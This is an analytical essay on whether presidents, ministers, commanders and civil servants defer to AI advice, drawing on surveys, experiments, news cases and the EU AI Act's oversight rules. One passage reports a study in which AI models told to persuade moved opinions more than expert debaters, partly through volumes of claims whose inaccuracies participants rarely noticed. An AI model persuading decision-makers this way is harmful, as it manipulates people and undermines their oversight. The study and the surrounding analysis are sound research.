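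The result also seems to conflict with accounts of the war in Gaza. Another reader of the blog quotes the paper on reports that many Israeli operators approved suggestions from Lavender, an AI system that identified suspected fighters, in as little as 20 seconds. People may well be more careful when researchers are watching than in the middle of a war. But Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that the army's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence its commanders accepted. If they are right, commanders made the most important decision about trusting the system when they chose how much uncertainty to allow, before any operator saw a name. An experiment with individual operators can't detect deference by commanders.

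Shereshevsky is more worried about the number of targets than about deference. In his example, a traditional process identifies 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day. A commander who rejected half of the AI's targets would still approve about 9,000 a year, so the AI could transform the war despite a 50% override rate. Shereshevsky points out that this part of his argument is theoretical, and that we don't know whether armies without such systems would cause much less destruction.

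### Senior American officers

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveys officers who are much closer to political power. They were attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges when Paul Lushenko surveyed them in October 2023. Most were aged 36 to 55, and the US military draws its generals and admirals from officers like them.

In this conjoint survey, each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the US Army used in a large war against an equally strong opponent. Lushenko varied nine features of the technology at random, including its accuracy, the degree of human control and the number of civilians killed. The officers rated their trust in each version, which let him estimate how much each feature affected that trust.

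On a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust), the average ratings included:

- 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise
- 0.68 for systems that shared control with a human and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones
- 0.47 for systems that caused the most civilian deaths
- 0.67 for systems under international regulation and 0.66 for those under US regulation

It made no reliable difference which other countries had adopted the technology, even if they were China or Russia.

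These officers clearly trust an accurate intelligence tool more than a weapon that acts alone, rather than trusting all "AI" equally. Lushenko also argues that his results contradict claims that soldiers defer to machines uncritically. The survey can't show whether they do, because nobody in it received advice from an AI or made a decision. It also gave the officers the number of people the technology would kill or save, which a commander would find out only after using it.

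The officers rated technology for an army in the field, including systems for carrying out strikes, but Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, such as how to handle an escalating crisis. The officers' views of a chatbot that advises a president on whether to go to war might be quite different. Lushenko suggests that other researchers add scenarios about strategic questions such as deterrence or how to end a war.

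Trust may not determine whether officers use a system. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that officers can approve technology they don't trust. In his later paper, he notes that they may have no choice about adopting AI if politicians and senior commanders tell them to. One officer in the survey wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but added that AI was a big part of the future. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reports that American service members generally question the merits of partnering with AI in a war against a major power.

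There is also weak evidence that officers trusted AI more if they thought Congress should approve its use. Lushenko suggests that political approval may help protect commanders from blame when something goes wrong. If so, some officers may follow an AI to protect themselves from blame, as some Virginia judges may have done with low risk scores.

### Civil servants and selective adherence

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc carried out the main experiments on civil servants in the Netherlands and published them in 2022. They tested for automation bias and for selective adherence, which means following algorithmic advice mainly when it matches one's existing beliefs, here stereotypes about social groups.

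Participants had to make a decision about school teachers' employment. They received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that gave them reason to doubt the prediction. If people are especially prone to rely on machines, participants should have followed the algorithm more often than the expert.

Participants followed the algorithm no more than the human expert in both the first experiment (605 participants) and the second (904). In the second, they also showed selective adherence, following a prediction more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's group. They did so equally whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

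The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. They also followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert, but they showed no sign of selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the difference may be due to a recent scandal, which could have made the civil servants more alert to biased algorithms. The Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, relying in part on an algorithm that had discriminatory effects. This explanation is plausible, but nobody had tested similar civil servants before the scandal, so professional training or chance could also explain the difference.

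The finding on automation bias is better supported, since it appeared in all three experiments. But it has the same limit as the Israeli study, because participants could have trusted both sources too much.

A later Dutch experiment suggests that selective adherence extends beyond stereotypes. In a study published in 2023, Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen gave police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a crime prediction system. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Adding explanations did not increase their trust.

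This pattern could limit the harm from a bad system, because officials would reject advice that conflicts with what they know. It would also limit the benefit of a good system, which is most useful when it corrects a mistaken belief. Acceptance rates may rise without anyone deferring, because officials would be accepting advice they already agreed with.

These civil servants and police officers mostly apply policy to individual cases, as the judges and hotline staff in the override records did. A head of government decides what the policy should be, often without a close precedent. The closest parallel is probably a minister who asks an AI about a policy she is already committed to. If she behaves like the police officers, she will welcome its support and dismiss its objections.

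### National-security professionals

Logg, Minson and Moore's research on algorithm appreciation included a small sample of US national-security professionals who regularly made forecasts in their jobs.

The professionals moved less toward the algorithm's advice than members of the public did, which reduced their accuracy. They under-relied on the advice, though not necessarily because of algorithm aversion.

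The West Point cadets and the professionals were both slower than the public to follow advice. This helped the cadets, who received advice no better than chance, but hurt the professionals, who received good advice. Expertise seems to make people more independent, which is valuable only if they can also recognise advice that is better than their own judgment.

This research was done years before ChatGPT, and the advice in it was a number from an unnamed algorithm. A modern chatbot could answer an analyst's objections, which might lead her to defer more often. But she might also notice errors in its arguments that a single number would not have revealed.

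### Leaders who consult chatbots

Surveys of public officials can have the same limitation as surveys of executives. Horowitz and Kahn (2021) studied what shapes US local officials' attitudes toward adopting AI, but those attitudes don't show whether the officials would follow or override its advice.

The best-known case of a head of government using a chatbot is Ulf Kristersson, who discussed his use of AI with the newspaper *Dagens Industri* in August 2025, when he was Sweden's prime minister. Thanh Danh (2025), in *AI in government?*, quotes him as saying he used AI "quite often", if only "for a second opinion". His examples of what he asked included what others had done and "should we think the complete opposite?" He named ChatGPT and a French tool, and said other members of his cabinet also used AI in their daily work.

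His remarks caused a public argument in Sweden. UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT*, a Ukrainian news report based on *The Guardian*'s coverage, takes its title from the criticism. His spokesperson replied that he did not put sensitive information into the tools, which addresses security but not the concern that a chatbot might influence how an elected leader governs.

Some coverage claimed more than Kristersson did. According to the headline of Thanh Danh's article, Kristersson turned to ChatGPT "for decisions", while Min (2025), in *Sweden's prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*, describes him as using it to brainstorm and get a second opinion. A second opinion implies that he already had a first, from himself or his advisers. Asking whether to think the opposite is also a way to test a view, and it resembles the one-line request that made Okumura's models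 more careful.

We don't know what he did with the answers. He may have dropped a planned policy after a chatbot criticised it, or read the criticism and carried on. He may also have asked for the opposite view only when he felt unsure, which would leave his most confident mistakes unchallenged. If the chatbot ever did change his mind, we can't tell from his remarks whether the change was justified.

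The second case is Major General William "Hank" Taylor, who was acting commander of the Eighth Army, the US Army's force in South Korea. In October 2025 he told reporters at a conference in the United States that "Chat and I are really close lately", according to DefenseScoop's *Eighth Army commander eyes generative AI to inform how he leads*. He said the Eighth Army was regularly using AI to predict its supply needs, and he hoped AI would help more with intelligence.

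Taylor also said that he had been working with his soldiers on how individuals make decisions, and that he was "asking and trying to build models to help all of us". He mentioned personal decisions that affected his organisation and its readiness as well as himself. This could mean that he asked a chatbot what to do, or that he used one to study how people make decisions in general, as he might have used a book.

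An Eighth Army spokesman later said that Taylor did not use AI tools for personnel, operational or command decisions, according to *US Army says it is not replacing 'human decision-making' with AI*, a report by the conservative American news outlet The Blaze. The spokesman said Taylor had experimented with public tools and Army-approved language models to learn how they worked. The Army did not say whether "Chat" meant ChatGPT.

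The Army had an obvious interest in reassuring people, and its statement is more definite than anything Taylor said. But it doesn't contradict his remarks, which were vague and included no example of an order that AI had changed. He could also be deferring to AI indirectly, through his staff's supply forecasts, as an executive who never opens a chatbot might.

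## How far the business findings apply to high public office

Many executives say they defer to AI, but this is weak evidence that presidents, ministers and commanders will too. The survey results conflict, and they rely on executives' own accounts. Even perfect surveys of executives would apply to political leaders only if the two groups were similar people, with similar tasks and incentives, who got similar advice under similar safeguards.

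### Who the surveys left out

The business surveys included few public officials or none. SAP, Dataiku and the central banks surveyed people at companies, and Confluent limited its sample to the private sector. BCG's *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), a survey of 2,360 executives in 16 markets, included the public sector, but public-sector respondents appear to make up only about 1% of the sample, or roughly 24 people. Even if BCG had picked them at random, a group that small would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. BCG also asked mainly about investment and confidence in AI, not about whether executives follow its advice.

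Politicians might still resemble executives, since ministers also manage people. If managing people makes someone trust AI, as Charter's figures hint, ministers would be expected to trust it too. But a survey of office workers can't show whether they do.

The few leaders whose habits we know about differ widely. According to The Business Times' *AI won't replace the president. It might govern our decisions*, South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, said before taking office that he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for research and data analysis. By contrast, Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026) reports that neither Britain's technology secretary nor its AI minister had used a chatbot for ministerial business since their appointments in September 2025. A country has only one head of government at a time, and even if we knew that a third of all leaders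 deferred to AI, we couldn't tell whether a particular president was one of them.

### Political questions and political incentives

A company can usually judge a decision by its effect on profits, at least eventually. Governments often have no agreed measure of success, and a chatbot's answer to a political question can depend heavily on how the leader words it.

Lee posted a response from Google's Gemini to support his position on whether the heads of investigative agencies should attend cabinet meetings. Na Kyung-won, an opposition politician, replied that Gemini's output also included a warning that one legal justification for their attendance could threaten the agencies' political neutrality. According to The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026), she accused Lee of wording his question to get the answer he wanted. His office said he had used Gemini to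 verify legal facts, not to make government decisions.

If Lee already held his view when he consulted Gemini, he was agreeing with it rather than deferring to it, which looks more like selective adherence. The Korea Times also cites the researchers Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler, who note that chatbots can give different responses to identical questions. A leader could therefore get a supportive answer by repeating the same question.

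Executives and politicians also have different reasons to talk about using AI, since it may impress an executive's board but exposes a politician to the risk of ridicule. After Ulf Kristersson described asking chatbots for a second opinion, a newspaper editorial accused him of joining a technological craze promoted by economic elites, according to Euronews' *لم نصوت لتشات جي بي تي* (2025). When reporters asked Donald Trump in September 2026 how he used AI, he said that he did use it, but "I don't want to tell you that."

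Fear of criticism might make leaders use AI less, or only make them quieter about it. It would be hard to tell which from a survey of heads of government. Hiding its use is worse, because advisers and journalists can't question AI advice they don't know the leader has received.

### Reasons to expect more deference, or less

Some features of high office could make a leader defer more than an executive would, and others less. The table shows how far the studies described earlier tested each feature.

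| Feature of high office | Likely effect | Tested or conjectured |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | More deference | Tested on pathologists and people solving puzzles, with little effect |
| Decisions on many unfamiliar subjects | More | Partly tested: online participants missed most AI errors that required knowledge of accounting rules |
| Slow or missing feedback | More | Tested on people solving puzzles, who learned to resist a bad AI only when they were told the right answers |
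| Someone else to blame | More | Conjectured from what judges in Virginia told researchers |
| Expert staff | Less | Conjectured; a second crew member did not help students in a flight simulator |
| Rival agencies, courts, legislatures and the press | Less | Partly tested: students who had to justify their accuracy made fewer errors |
| Political conviction | Less, when the advice is unwelcome | Tested on Dutch police officers, who followed advice that matched their intuition |

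None of those tests used political leaders, so applying any of them to a president is conjecture.

A lack of feedback is probably a bigger problem for ministers than for executives. The results of a pension reform may arrive long after the minister who chose it has left office. She does hear quickly whether the reform is popular, but she can't judge from that whether the AI's forecast was right.

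Political opponents are the safeguard with no close counterpart in business. Our retail executive has no rival department whose job is to find faults in her plan, whereas a foreign ministry may contest a defence ministry's paper line by line. But opponents can only challenge decisions they know about, and although a parliament may spend months on a bill, a decision to strike a target may involve only a handful of people for an hour. A leader's freedom to follow bad AI advice may therefore depend more on the kind of decision than on the office she holds.

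### Deference through staff

A leader who never uses AI tools may still sign advice that AI wrote. The British government's spokesperson told Tech.eu that the two technology ministers don't personally use chatbots for their ministerial work, but that the government uses AI tools "to support the work that they direct". One tool, Consult, helped analyse more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) mentions another, Redbox, which the government has used to streamline ministers' workflows.

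American legislators have a similar route. Market Realist's *US Senate members can now use ChatGPT and other AI tools* reports that a memo from a Senate administrator allows Gemini, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot for official work. The memo suggested Copilot for tasks including preparing talking points and briefing material. A case in the House came to light only because the staff of Representative Anna Paulina Luna accidentally left text generated by Anthropic's Claude in the summary of an amendment to a defence bill.

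AI wording may also have reached a prime minister's speech. Enikos.gr's *Σάλος στη Βρετανία*, a Greek report on a story in *The Mail on Sunday*, says a train passenger saw a speechwriter for Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, asking ChatGPT to improve a passage on Margaret Thatcher's legacy. The chatbot suggested mentioning lost workers' clubs and choirs, and Burnham's speech mentioned both. This concerned rhetoric, not policy, but an AI recommendation could reach a prime minister through a briefing in the same way.

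An illustrative example shows what happens when each person relies on the next. Suppose AI advice is wrong 10% of the time, staff catch half of the errors, and the leader catches 30% of those that remain:

wrong advice that passes = AI error rate × share that staff miss × share that the leader misses

That gives 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 3.5%. If the leader assumes that her staff have checked everything and catches nothing herself, the rate rises to 5%. The table applies these rates to 40 decisions a year, the number that chief executives reported to Dataiku, and adds a case in which the staff also leave the checking to someone else.

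| | Wrong advice that passes | Over 40 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and leader both check | 3.5% | 1.4 |
| Only staff check | 5% | 2.0 |
| Nobody checks | 10% | 4.0 |

The staff would have to catch 65% of the errors instead of 50% to make up for a leader who has stopped checking. The leader's 30% catch rate may be an overestimate, because the errors that get past specialists are likely to be the hardest to see.

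But advisers also make mistakes without AI. If their own advice were wrong 20% of the time and everyone checked it just as carefully, wrong advice would get through 7% of the time. The leader would then be better off with AI advice that only her staff had checked. The example also leaves out good advice that staff or the leader reject.

The staff's ability to catch errors may not last. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people keep the skill to oversee an AI system through practice, and that the AI now does the work that gave them that practice. An official who has written fifty briefings on sanctions can recognize a bad one, but a successor who has only edited AI drafts may not be able to. The paper does not measure this effect, but De-Arteaga and colleagues raised the same doubt about new staff on the child-welfare hotline.

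### Irreversible, secret and shared mistakes

The same rate of deference to AI can do far more damage in government than in retail. The retail executive could test her plan in two shops, and a president can sometimes try a policy in one region, but a missile strike can't be tried on a small scale first.

Secrecy reduces the number of people who might spot an error, and it may also make the advice worse. Keeping sensitive information out of chatbots, as Kristersson's spokesperson said he does, is sensible, but a leader who asks one about a security crisis must then leave out some of the most important facts. She would need to remember that the answer, however confident it sounds, is based on incomplete information.

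The small number of suppliers also matters, because offices that rely on the same model may all make the same mistake. ChatGPT appears in reports on Kristersson, Lee and Burnham's speechwriter, and Gemini in reports on Lee and the US Senate.

Suppose five departments comment on a proposal, and each uses an AI that is wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are unrelated, the chance that three or more departments are wrong is about 0.9%. If all five use one model and it gives them the same answer, the chance is 10%. The average number of wrong departments is the same in both cases. But in the second case, a minister who sees five departments agree has received only one opinion. The true risk is probably between these two figures, since a model's answers vary and officials add their own knowledge.

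### Advice designed to persuade

Someone could also use AI advice to steer a leader deliberately. The best evidence on how well that might work comes from four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026).

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person without being told which, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who helped choose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average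 donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers.

The advantage seems to come from the amount of information. When the researchers limited AI to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had been coached against it. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants were very poor at noticing which partners had made things up. A minister should therefore be careful about judging a briefing's quality by how many facts it contains.

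Hackenburg and colleagues studied paid volunteers talking to strangers, and little depended on the volunteers' answers. This limits what the results imply about leaders. A minister also has advisers who can rebut what a chatbot tells her, and she may trust them far more than a stranger. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade, which the maker of an ordinary chatbot may not do. AI's advantage over humans was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0), but leaders often want advice on subjects they don't know well.

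When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decline is reassuring about public opinion but less so about government, because a minister can sign an order the same afternoon. She may also consult a chatbot every day, and the experiments didn't test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

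The researchers warn that companies that build AI could gain influence by choosing which positions their models will argue for, even if every user has equal access. With only a few models in use, one such choice could affect many governments at once. This warning is not evidence that any company has done so.

### Whether the EU's AI Act would help

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act names automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe it is the first EU rule to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people who oversee them to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output. Those people must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the output.

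The rule does not apply yet. *Article 14*, an annotated online copy, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

Even then, Article 14 probably won't apply to a minister's own use of a chatbot. Annex III covers fields such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings, so a tool built to assess asylum claims could well be high-risk. But a general-purpose chatbot that a minister asks about sanctions doesn't obviously fit either annex. The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so it doesn't cover many of the systems a commander uses. Of the heads of government mentioned in this section, only Kristersson governed an EU country.

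Even the listed fields have a gap, because a supplier can judge that its own system poses no significant risk, for example because the system isn't meant to replace or influence a human assessment. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on a system its supplier meant only as support, and that no authority reviews the supplier's judgment beforehand.

If Article 14 did cover the minister's chatbot, it would help her little, because she can already ignore the chatbot's advice. Her difficulty is knowing when to ignore it, and she would be overseeing a tool she relies on. *Judges-in-the-loop* describes a similar arrangement in courts, which may assign oversight of an AI system to the judges who use it.

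Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, has a broader objection to rules of this kind. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies and found two flaws. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require, and the policies then make faulty algorithms look acceptable because a human is nominally in charge. He also says that overseers often have many cases and little time. He would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and win public approval before adopting it.

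One reply is that Article 14 requires more than the policies Green criticises. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) stresses that the Act requires people to oversee a system "effectively", so having someone approve each decision is not enough. A person who monitors the whole system and can step in may offer better protection than one who approves every case without thinking. Laux and Ruschemeier likewise argue that suppliers should have to reduce automation bias in practice, not just warn about it.

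These replies improve the legal standard, but they don't answer Green's point about ability, because a legal requirement to spot errors doesn't make people good at it. Green's evidence is also incomplete. The child-welfare hotline staff caught many wrong scores, so some people can oversee some systems. But they had the original records and a steady stream of similar cases, and a head of government has neither.

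Enforcement would be hardest in the highest offices. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a single decision can rarely prove automation bias, and that courts often can't establish what the unbiased decision would have been. Clerks' decisions in hundreds of similar cases might reveal a pattern, but a prime minister may decide only once whether to impose a particular sanction.

Green's approach may be more useful for the tools staff use to write briefings. Before adopting one, a government could plant errors in AI-drafted papers and count how many its officials catch, which would replace the invented 50% in the earlier example with a measured figure. That test would be much harder to run on a chatbot that a minister consults privately on her own phone.
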